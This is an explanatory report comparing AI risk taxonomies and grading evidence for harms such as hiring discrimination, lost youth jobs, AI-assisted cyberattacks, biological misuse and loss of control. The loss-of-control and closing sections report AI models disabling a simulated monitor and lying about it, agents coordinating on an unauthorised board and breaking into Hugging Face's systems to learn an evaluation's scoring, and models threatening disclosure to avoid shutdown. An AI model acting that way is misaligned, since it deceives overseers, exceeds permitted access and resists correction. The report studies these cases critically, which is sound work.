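| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination 63%, toxic content 33%, unequal performance across groups 16% | 70% |
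| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy 56%, attacks on AI systems 34% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | False information 37%, loss of a shared reality 16% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance 51%, cyberattacks and weapons 60%, fraud and scams 37% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance 33%, loss of human agency 34% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power 41%, inequality and worse jobs 44%, devaluation of human effort 32%, competitive dynamics 21%, governance failure 27%, environmental harm 38% | 77% |
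| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals 49%, dangerous capabilities 26%, lack of capability or robustness 56%, lack of transparency 30%, AI welfare and rights 3%, multi-agent risks 7% | 78% |

Researchers usually call "AI pursuing its own goals" misaligned AI. "AI welfare" concerns harm to AI systems themselves, if any ever become able to suffer. "Multi-agent risks" arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding on prices. Cyberattacks and weapons is subdomain 4.2 in the paper but 4.3 on the MIT AI Risk Repository's website, in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, so anyone who cites subdomains by number should check which list they are using.

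The frameworks seem fairly balanced on the central dispute between present harms and catastrophes. Discrimination is covered by 63% of them and cyberattacks and weapons by 60%, while misaligned AI is covered by 49% and lost or worse jobs by 44%. Neither side can say that its concerns have been left out. However, the typical framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* covers the most, with 20.

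A shared scheme like this lets people search across very different documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT researchers worked with CSET to sort more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. An official looking for rules on scams can then find them even if the drafters used another word.

### Lists of harms and lists of catastrophes

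The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model harms by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as privacy leaks, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Many entries from other frameworks fit none of these areas. The largest group of them concerned failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that escape control, so Slattery and colleagues added a seventh domain for them.

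That gap was typical of the early harm lists. Slattery and colleagues' coding allows a comparison of three influential ones. Weidinger and colleagues' first version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), covers 13 of the 24 subdomains but nothing in the seventh domain. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Renee Shelby of Google Research and colleagues, covers ten subdomains. It also has nothing in the seventh domain and leaves out cyberattacks and weapons, but it includes quite small harms, such as the extra effort people must put into a system that works badly for them.

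*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published the same year by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, covers six subdomains: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, concentration of power, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and misaligned AI. It does not cover discrimination, privacy, or job losses.

Shelby's list and Hendrycks's list share only two subdomains. One covers disinformation and surveillance, and the other covers concentration of power. Even these don't always cover the same risks. Under concentration of power, Shelby and colleagues include AI that widens existing inequalities between groups, while Hendrycks and colleagues include governments that use AI for censorship and oppression. The two teams were answering different questions, since Shelby's team asked how algorithms harm people and Hendrycks's team asked what could bring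 down a society.

The rest of the literature is less divided than these two lists suggest. In Slattery and colleagues' coding, about three in five of the frameworks that cover misaligned AI also cover discrimination, compared with about two in three of those that don't. Weidinger and colleagues also added misaligned AI to the 2023 version of their scheme.

### A decision tree for accountability

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, started from the people who build AI. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, borrow a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis. The engineer puts the accident at the top and splits it with yes-or-no questions until every possible case has a place. Here the accident is harm from AI on the scale of a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. The questions run as follows:

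1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though no single firm was responsible.
2. If there is such a group, did it expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, bigger than expected. Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot for talking through personal stress that becomes far more popular than its makers planned. It advises whole groups of friends to get away from their stressors, and they leave their jobs and colleges together.
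3. If the group did expect a major impact, did it also expect a substantial risk? If not, the harm is Type 3, worse than expected. Their example is an email assistant that learns to make users nervous about offending people, because nervous users accept more of its drafts.
4. If the group foresaw the harm, did it intend it? If not, the harm is Type 4, wilful indifference. A company accepts damage to society as a side effect of making money, much as a factory accepts pollution.
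5. If the group intended the harm, was it acting for a state? Criminals fall under Type 5 and states under Type 6.

Every case has a place in the tree, but Critch and Russell admit that this alone is of little use. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it would be useless. They argue that a useful taxonomy has to reveal new risks or point to helpful measures.

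Type 1 probably passes that test. Most technical papers on large-scale risk at the time dealt with a single misaligned system, whereas this category covers harm that has no single culprit. Critch and Russell illustrate it with two stories. In one, employers use a free tool that predicts whether an applicant is likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the same tool and arrest more of the unemployed, and those arrests make the next round of predictions worse. In the other story, fully automated companies trade more and more with one another and less and less for people's benefit, until they use up the farmland and water that humans need to live.

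A critic of algorithmic bias might have written the first story, and the second ends with the possible extinction of humanity. Critch and Russell put them in the same category because in both they see many separate decisions adding up to harm that nobody chose and nobody can stop. Part of humanity loses power over its own life in the first story, and all of humanity does in the second. A regulator who learned to detect the first kind of spiral would have some of the tools for the second, though the comparison doesn't show that the second story is likely.

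The later questions are harder to answer because they depend on what a company knew and wanted, which outsiders rarely learn before a lawsuit or a leak. A single internal memo can be enough to reclassify a product from Type 3 to Type 4.

### The 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks

The EU's AI Act made "systemic risk" a legal term before anyone had surveyed what researchers meant by it. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) attempted such a survey in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, 1,452 of them unique. Three researchers independently screened all of these and settled disagreements by discussion, then checked 112 closely and kept 86.

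From these they drew up 13 categories of systemic risk:

- control (AI acting against human interests)
- democracy
- discrimination
- economy
- environment
- fundamental rights
- governance
- harms to non-humans (animals, and any AI that can suffer)
- information
- irreversible change (to social structures, culture and relationships)
- power
- security
- warfare

Uuk and colleagues list the categories alphabetically to avoid suggesting that some matter more than others. They describe the risks found in the literature and take no position on whether any of them is plausible. They call this a first version, based on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, and plan to follow it with a more careful coding.

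They also list 50 sources of risk separately, such as biased training data, overreliance on automated advice, and races between developers. This is an advantage over a single long list, for reasons given in the section below on mixed causes and harms.

Uuk and colleagues adopt the AI Act's definition but read it broadly, as covering large-scale risks to society, so discrimination and environmental harm count as systemic risks. The drafters of the EU's code, as described earlier, read the same definition more strictly. The taxonomy shows that academics who write about large-scale risk include discrimination in it, but it can't settle what the law means.

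The search terms also shaped the result. The team searched for phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic risk" and "societal harm", so it would have missed a paper on biased hiring that used none of them. The taxonomy is also not independent of MIT's, because Slattery and Uuk co-authored both papers and Uuk's framework is one of the 74 in the Repository.

### Two cases in four schemes

Two hypothetical cases show how much a risk's category depends on the classification scheme. In the first, a software company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model and trains it on the past decisions of employers who mostly hired people under 40. The tool learns to mark down CVs that describe long careers. In the second, a criminal gang tells a commercial AI agent to break into a hospital's network and copy patients' records. The gang then demands a ransom.

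| Scheme | Hiring tool | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism (International AI Safety Report) | Malfunction | Malicious use |
| Type of harm (MIT domain taxonomy) | Unfair discrimination | Cyberattacks and weapons |
| Cause (MIT causal taxonomy) | AI, unintentional, after deployment; or human, unintentional, before deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Accountability (TASRA) | Type 3, or Type 4 if the company knew; Type 1 if no one group is accountable | Type 5, or Type 4 on a strict reading |

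The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report classified bias as a malfunction, but that is an odd word for the hiring tool. The tool repeats past decisions, as its makers trained it to do, and an employer who prefers young staff may even be pleased with it. If every employer in town buys the tool, the risk starts to look systemic.

Even the row for type of harm is less clear than it seems, because a cyberattack is an act, not a harm. The harms are the operations the hospital has to cancel and the loss of privacy from the records the gang has stolen. Slattery and colleagues put each entry only in its most relevant subdomain, so an entry like this would not be counted in the figures for privacy.

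The cause assigned to a risk depends on how the risk is worded, so two true descriptions of the same risk can be classified differently. "The model learned to reject older people" is classified as a risk caused by AI after deployment, while "the company chose biased data" is classified as one caused by people before deployment.

The most interesting disagreement is in the last row. Critch and Russell's questions concern the AI's creators, and the agent was created by a company, not the gang. If the company foresaw that criminals would use the agent this way and released it anyway, the tree leads to Type 4, wilful indifference. Critch and Russell would probably still choose Type 5, since under that heading they discuss delivery-drone software repurposed to deliver explosives. But on a strict reading, both cases can fall under Type 4, because one company knew that its tool rejected older people,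 the other knew that gangs would misuse its agent, and both kept selling. The other three schemes put the two cases far apart. A legislator might learn more from seeing them together, because in both a company could have prevented the harm and had a financial reason not to.

The cyberattack also changes category if nobody ordered it. For example, no criminal gang was behind OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. In such a case, the mechanism is a malfunction and the cause is AI, even if the victim suffers the same damage.

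### Causes mixed with harms

The MIT domain taxonomy lists both harms, such as loss of privacy, and causes of harm, such as "competitive dynamics". A patient whose medical records leak has already been harmed, while competition between AI companies may lead to harm later, for example if a company skips a safety test to stay ahead. A category is a cause if who gets hurt depends on what happens next. By this test, governance failure, lack of transparency and dangerous capabilities are also causes.

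Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy covers both hazards and harms, but mixing the two becomes a problem when someone ranks the categories or adds them up. For example, a company might rush out a model that then leaks patients' records because regulators never checked it. An official estimating the damage for each subdomain could count this one leak under competition, governance and privacy.

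Uuk and colleagues mostly avoid this by listing sources separately. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide for developers, similarly lists impacts on individuals, groups and society separately from factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic. These factors include "correlated bias and discrimination", along with weapons misuse and loss of control. Bias is correlated when many organisations rely on one model and so make the same unfair decisions. Separating causes from harms makes it easier to see that discrimination can also become a very large harm.

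### One risk in two categories

Slattery and colleagues give AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk that fits two categories. It belongs under misinformation because it is false and under malicious use because somebody spreads it on purpose. Researchers usually measure how common such overlaps are by having two people sort the same entries separately and counting their disagreements. Slattery and colleagues instead had one person code each entry, with discussion where necessary, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would reach the same results.

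Small differences between the percentages therefore mean very little. Discrimination leads cyberattacks and weapons by 63% to 60%, a difference of about two frameworks, and a different coder could easily have reversed the order.

Two reviewers could agree that privacy is a serious risk while having different risks in mind. One might mean a chatbot that repeats somebody's address from its training data, and the other might mean a government that uses AI to watch its citizens.

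### Slow harms that fit nowhere

Some harms build up gradually, with no clear date and no obvious culprit. For example, people who let AI make more and more of their decisions may lose the habit of judging for themselves. Critch and Russell compare such harm to small amounts of lead in food, which nobody notices in any one meal. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than an accident, and some researchers argue that these risks could add up to an existential risk.

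Harms such as loss of human agency are hard to place in the causal taxonomy. Half of the entries for that risk have "other" as the entity and 48% have "other" as the intent, compared with 13% and 17% for fraud and scams.

Two of the seven domains in the MIT taxonomy make up about 26% of all entries in the frameworks but few of the recorded incidents. They cover overreliance, loss of agency, jobs, inequality, concentration of power and the environment. The AI Incident Database includes 988 reported cases that software classified using a version of the taxonomy. The other five domains account for 948 of them, which leaves at most 40, or 4%, for these two.

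The software may have misfiled some cases, but the main reason is surely that gradual harms produce no single event to report, which is probably also why the UN panel's briefs leave them out. Officials who rely on incident counts will therefore underestimate slow harms, many of which are already under way. This bias favours some present harms, such as scams, over others, such as worsening jobs, so it does not follow the usual divide between present harms and catastrophe.

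### Mentions mistaken for importance

Discrimination has the highest percentage in the Repository, at 63%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons. These percentages don't rank the risks by importance because, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, their counts don't measure how likely or severe a risk is. The counts also don't all represent separate opinions, since Weidinger is the first author of three of the frameworks.

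The order also depends on whether one counts frameworks or entries. Discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks and misaligned AI in 49%, but misaligned AI has a slightly larger share of entries, 7% to 6%, because frameworks that cover it tend to divide it more finely. Multi-agent risks appear in only 7% of frameworks but make up 3% of entries, almost as many as concentration of power, which 41% of frameworks cover. This is probably largely because one of the few frameworks that cover multi-agent risks deals with nothing else.

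A risk may be rarely mentioned because it is small or just because it is new. Only 26% of the frameworks cover dangerous capabilities, but the experts who rated the 24 subdomains for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated them among the five most likely to lead to catastrophe even with some safeguards in place. Discrimination, the subdomain that the frameworks cover most often, was not among those five.

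## Grading the evidence for present and catastrophic harms

A list of AI risks usually puts harms that have already reached the courts next to harms that nobody has ever seen. Four questions help to tell how well anyone has established each of them:

- Has anyone observed the harm outside a laboratory?
- Did AI cause it?
- How common is it?
- How far does the finding extend to other places, other AI systems and later years?

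Suppose a bank buys a chatbot in March and hires no graduates that autumn. The missing jobs are easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether the chatbot was the cause, because interest rates also rose that summer and the bank might have stopped hiring anyway. It is also impossible to tell from one bank how many others did the same. Even a survey of every bank in the country would be poor evidence about hospitals, or about chatbots released two years later.

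A present harm is, by definition, one that somebody has documented. The other three questions may still lack good answers, and for discrimination the answers are surprisingly poor.

### Discrimination

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the last to give bias its own section, treated bias as an established harm. It cited well-documented racial bias in facial recognition, in programs that predict reoffending, and in healthcare tools that underestimated the needs of patients from minority groups. These are all single-purpose programs, whereas much of the evidence for general-purpose AI came from tests of what chatbots and image generators produce. The report also concluded that methods for reducing bias are unreliable and that the difficulty of proving harm may make it hard for policymakers to intervene.

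Researchers have since run much larger tests on hiring. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The researchers randomly assigned the applicants' apparent race and gender, so qualifications can't explain the average differences between groups. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired would differ by roughly one to three percentage points.

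Random assignment gives strong evidence of cause, but only under the conditions tested. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name and culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. Two careful experiments therefore gave opposite results for Black men. In both, models treated equally qualified people differently, but neither experiment shows which group is disadvantaged in real hiring.

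Employers often answer that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some of them with advice from a simulated AI. People who had no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people went along with it up to 90% of the time. The researchers built in the bias themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often hiring tools are biased.

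The largest court case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. It denies discriminating, and the order settled only that applicants could pursue the claim together. A rejected applicant can't see how the software scored anyone else, so a lawsuit may be the only way to get the records needed to determine whether it discriminates.

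Nobody knows how common such discrimination is, partly because the answer depends on the definition. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants hold the licence that a job requires. A tool that selects exactly the licensed applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects men at a higher rate. Selecting 40 of each would equalise the rates, but the tool would then have to reject ten licensed men and accept ten unlicensed women. Auditors will therefore disagree about which tool discriminates if some compare selection rates and others compare errors.

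The United Nations panel says evidence is growing that poorly designed or tested AI "can contribute to" discriminatory outcomes, which often affect women, children and racial minorities, but it does not estimate how often these outcomes occur. Its most alarming example involves Tigrinya, a language that seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation in Tigrinya has turned a sentence telling a patient about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. The panel warns that such errors can be life-threatening, but it cites no case in which one misled a patient.

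### Jobs for young workers

Labor researchers can count jobs very well, but they struggle to show what role AI played in changes in employment.

The best-known figures come from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used data up to June 2026, found no sign of job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

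The 19% is the gap in employment between young people in exposed occupations and their less exposed peers, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment among the less exposed peers stayed flat, the gap means that employment in the exposed occupations fell by 19%. If peer employment grew by 10%, the fall was about 11%, and if it grew by 25%, employment in the exposed occupations rose slightly. The gap can also widen because employers hire fewer young people, without dismissing anyone.

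An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported a gap of 16%. It controlled for shocks to individual firms, which rules out the possibility that exposed workers just happened to work for struggling companies. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them, and the pattern held even without technology firms. These findings make AI a plausible cause, though not a proven one.

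Four other countries give a less uniform picture:

- **Denmark.** In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%.
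- **France.** The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.
- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics (2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.
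- **South Korea.** The Bank of Korea counted 285,000 fewer employed people aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, and 268,000 of the lost jobs were in highly exposed industries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which cites these figures, notes that the bank could not isolate AI's effect.

Several of the differences come from how the studies were done. The Danish estimates are averages over workers of all ages, which can hide a fall that affects only new entrants. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, while the American gap kept widening until at least June 2026. The French result shows how both findings could be true in one country. If a firm stops offering permanent contracts to graduates but keeps its existing staff, it will hurt young people badly, but its headcount will barely change for years.

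The studies also differ in what they compare. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people whether they used chatbots, but most researchers don't have that information. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how several prominent teams instead score each occupation by its exposure to AI and check whether employment fell more where exposure was high. This method works with ordinary payroll data, but it also picks up anything else that hit the same occupations, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring. The Canadian result is a reason for caution, because if hiring of young people also fell where AI can do little of the work, some of the decline must have another cause.

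The dates raise a similar doubt. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI weakened in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can't have caused a decline that started earlier that year, although AI may well have deepened it later.

Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence available by December 2025 mixed. They see little effect of AI on total employment, but concentrated effects on some occupations and on junior staff. In one study they cite, writers on an online freelance platform were earning 5.2% less four months after ChatGPT's release. In another, demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

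The United Nations panel goes further, calling the difference between the American and Danish results evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions. That may be true, since Danish and American employers hire and dismiss people under very different rules. But the two studies also differ in period, age group and method, so the comparison can't show that institutions caused the difference. The panel is more careful elsewhere. It lists labour effects among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, warns that some companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, and points out that most of the evidence comes from rich countries and formal jobs.

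The evidence so far supports the claim that young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground, that AI is probably part of the reason, and that something similar may be happening in France. It doesn't support the claim that AI has caused mass unemployment, and it can't rule out that more capable systems will.

### Cyberattacks

Of the risks that could become catastrophes, cyberattacks have the best evidence because they are already happening. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. They were much less sure that AI had made attacks more frequent or more damaging. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations had risen by 87% in a year, but Bengio and colleagues judged AI's contribution to that kind of crime to be limited and probably secondary to other factors. Recorded attacks can also rise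 because defenders have become better at noticing them.

They described AI systems as good at parts of a cyberattack but unreliable over a whole operation. One system had found 77% of the flaws that a competition's organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, a developer reported an intrusion in which its models did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical points. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that AI carried out alone from beginning to end.

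That part of the assessment was soon out of date. By July the United Nations panel had reported that the best models reproduced 83% of the known flaws in a standard test, up from about 23% a year earlier. The same skill helps defenders. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks safely. The institute had hardened this one and had not planted any way in, but the two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's much easier network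 until April. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models' cyber capability as "Critical".

The models' task was easier because their usual safeguards were off, no one was actively defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut them out. The result is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do to an unattended network, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks will succeed next year.

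### Biological misuse

For biological weapons, neither international review cites an attack that AI made possible. The evidence consists almost entirely of tests.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But besides answers to questions about laboratory work, an attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle these still are.

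Researchers try to close that gap with uplift studies, in which one group works with AI and a similar group has only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier studies showed small effects or none, most of them statistically insignificant, while a more recent one by a developer showed substantial uplift. The earlier studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and they tested models that are now obsolete.

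Researchers cannot lawfully or ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so these studies use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process. Developers also withhold some results because publishing them could be dangerous. The studies may overstate the risk if the harmless task is easier than the real one, or understate it because most evaluators test one tool at a time, while an attacker could combine several.

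There is also a dispute about whether AI mostly helps people who are already skilled, which would make a small group more efficient, or beginners, which would enlarge the group. Governments worry more about the second outcome. The available studies are not enough to resolve the dispute.

Less has changed on biological misuse since February than on cybersecurity. In April 2026 scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers from several countries, warned in a consensus statement that better models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The World Internet Conference cites the statement as part of its case for preparing early. In July the United Nations panel agreed that the risk is increasing but wrote that its actual extent remains poorly understood. The April statement is good evidence that well-informed people are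 worried, but it adds no measurement of how much an untrained person could achieve with a current model.

### Loss of control

No one has observed a loss of control from which recovery was extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues therefore broke the scenario into three conditions that researchers can study separately. AI systems would need the capability to undermine control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity.

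In February 2026 the evidence on all three was thin. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Leading models could also sometimes detect that they were being tested, which made reassuring results harder to trust. Agents still failed at long tasks and lost track of what they were doing, but the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

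In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

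This event actually happened and had a victim, so it is stronger evidence than any simulation. It shows that large numbers of agents can act together in ways their operators neither intended nor noticed in time. It doesn't show that people could not regain control. A cybersecurity evaluation is also an unusual setting, because breaking into computers is close to what the agents were there to do, so the event leaves open whether agents that book travel or write reports would ever behave similarly.

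Such incidents can have different causes even when they are all attributed to AI. The World Internet Conference distinguishes the Hugging Face case, in which a model got around controls, from incidents that Anthropic disclosed the same summer. In those, people had set up the test environment incorrectly, which let the models reach outside systems. Counting both as "AI went out of control" would hide a difference that matters for prevention.

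METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

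METR's reason for its "low" estimate matters more than the rating itself, because it affects whether the rating will hold for later models. The reasoning rests more on the models' limited capability than on their being trained to behave safely, so the estimate has to be made again for each stronger model.

### What incident counts can show

Officials who want a single measure of harm often turn to incident databases. The largest is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average in 2026 was about 50% higher than in 2025.

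Software collects these records from news reports, groups the reports that seem to cover the same event and classifies them. The World Internet Conference, which presents the figures, warns in a footnote that media coverage, reporting biases and changes in method all affect the totals, and that growth in records isn't the same as growth in incidents. More journalists now write about AI, and more companies use it. The monitor has no figure for how much AI is used, so readers can't tell from its totals whether each use has become more likely to cause harm.

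Incident totals depend heavily on the rules for counting. The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, less than a twelfth of the OECD's total. Although the absolute numbers mean very little, both totals rose steeply from the previous year, so the upward trend in publicly reported incidents is probably real.

The OECD monitor also labels incidents by the kind of harm, such as harm to fundamental rights, reputation, physical safety or economic assets. One incident can have several labels, and the World Internet Conference calculates each label's share of all labels, not of all incidents. Suppose 60 scams each have one label, for economic harm, and 40 deepfakes each have three, for rights, reputation and public interest. Economic harm then has 60 of the 180 labels, or a third, although it occurred in 60% of the incidents. The labels also don't measure severity, so a death and a sprained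 wrist each count once as physical harm.

Incident databases are useful for proving that a kind of harm exists and for alerting people to new kinds, but they are poor evidence of how common any harm is. Discrimination in hiring will be badly undercounted because most victims never learn that software rejected them, let alone why, whereas a celebrity deepfake will be in the news within hours. For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, the count is zero whether the danger is large or small.

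### Rating evidence and severity separately

Reviews can avoid confusing how well researchers understand a risk with how bad it would be by rating the two separately. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, did so in November 2026. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from universities, public bodies and companies, including Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu. The table summarises their ratings.

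| Type of risk | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing fast; strong for cyberattacks and fraud | Substantial harm already |
| Information integrity | False content keeps spreading; detection is unreliable | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses, with more chances of failure and overreliance | Growing harm, possibly significant |
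| Social cognition and structure | Slow effects on jobs, education and thinking, still emerging | Limited so far, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential | Little real-world exposure; mostly tests and expert judgement | Some harm emerging; potentially severe |

Unlike a single "risk score", the separation lets a minister see that the evidence on catastrophes is of a different kind from the evidence on fraud, and that weak evidence doesn't mean low stakes.

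The columns mix different kinds of information, though. The severity column combines harm that has already happened with harm that might, so it is unclear whether "substantial" ranks above or below "potentially severe". Some entries in the evidence column describe a trend instead of the quality of the research. An increase in high-risk uses of AI, for example, is a reason to expect more harm but doesn't show that harm has occurred. The ratings are also qualitative, with no thresholds that another team could apply to check them.

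Discrimination has no category of its own. The closest category is social and structural risks, which covers equality of opportunity. The authors rate its harm so far as limited. That rating might understate the harm to someone whom a biased tool has kept out of work for two years, and nobody has measured the harm well enough to call it limited or large.

### Two opposite errors

A harm that nobody has observed can still be likely. General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without causing a catastrophe, but this is only limited reassurance. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 53% every year, four years would pass without one about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly chances above roughly 53%. It is consistent with a yearly chance of one in ten or one in a million. The record also comes from the models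 of the past four years, which were much weaker than those now in use.

None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. The absence of past catastrophes is consistent with a very small risk, and anyone who argues for a large one needs other evidence.

The opposite error is to treat a laboratory result as a forecast. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. Researchers had invented the company, its staff and the situation. The tests showed that models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in a real office, because they would rarely face such a clear-cut choice there.

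This error is just as easy to make about present harms, although people usually accuse those who worry about catastrophe of making it. The experiment with 361,000 CVs was also a laboratory test. A headline that AI "costs Black men up to three in every hundred jobs" would present a result about five models and an imagined cut-off score as a finding about the labour market.

A fair comparison applies the same standard to both kinds of harm. The cyber range used an artificial network and the CVs were artificial too, so both call for equal caution. A reader who accepts the CVs as a warning sign should also take the range seriously. The table shows the state of the evidence in early December 2026.

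| Harm | Observed outside the laboratory? | Is AI the cause? | How common? | How far does the finding extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes, most clearly for single-purpose programs | Well shown in experiments; disputed in the largest court case | Unknown | Poorly; even the direction of bias varies between tests |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Yes, in several countries | Probably in part | Well measured in the United States as a 19% relative gap | Uncertain; near-zero average effects in Denmark up to 2024 |
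| Cyberattacks | Yes | AI use is clear; its effect on the number of attacks is not | Unknown; reported cases are rising | Tests extend well to unattended networks, less well to defended ones |
| Biological misuse | No attack cited in either international review | Tests suggest that AI helps, by a disputed amount | No cases to count | Poorly; the tests use harmless substitutes |
| Loss of control | Unsanctioned actions, yes; lasting loss of control, no | Yes in the Hugging Face case; partly human error in others | Unknown; much of the evidence is in developers' hands | Uncertain; METR's low estimate rests mainly on limited capabilities |

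## Putting different harms on one scale

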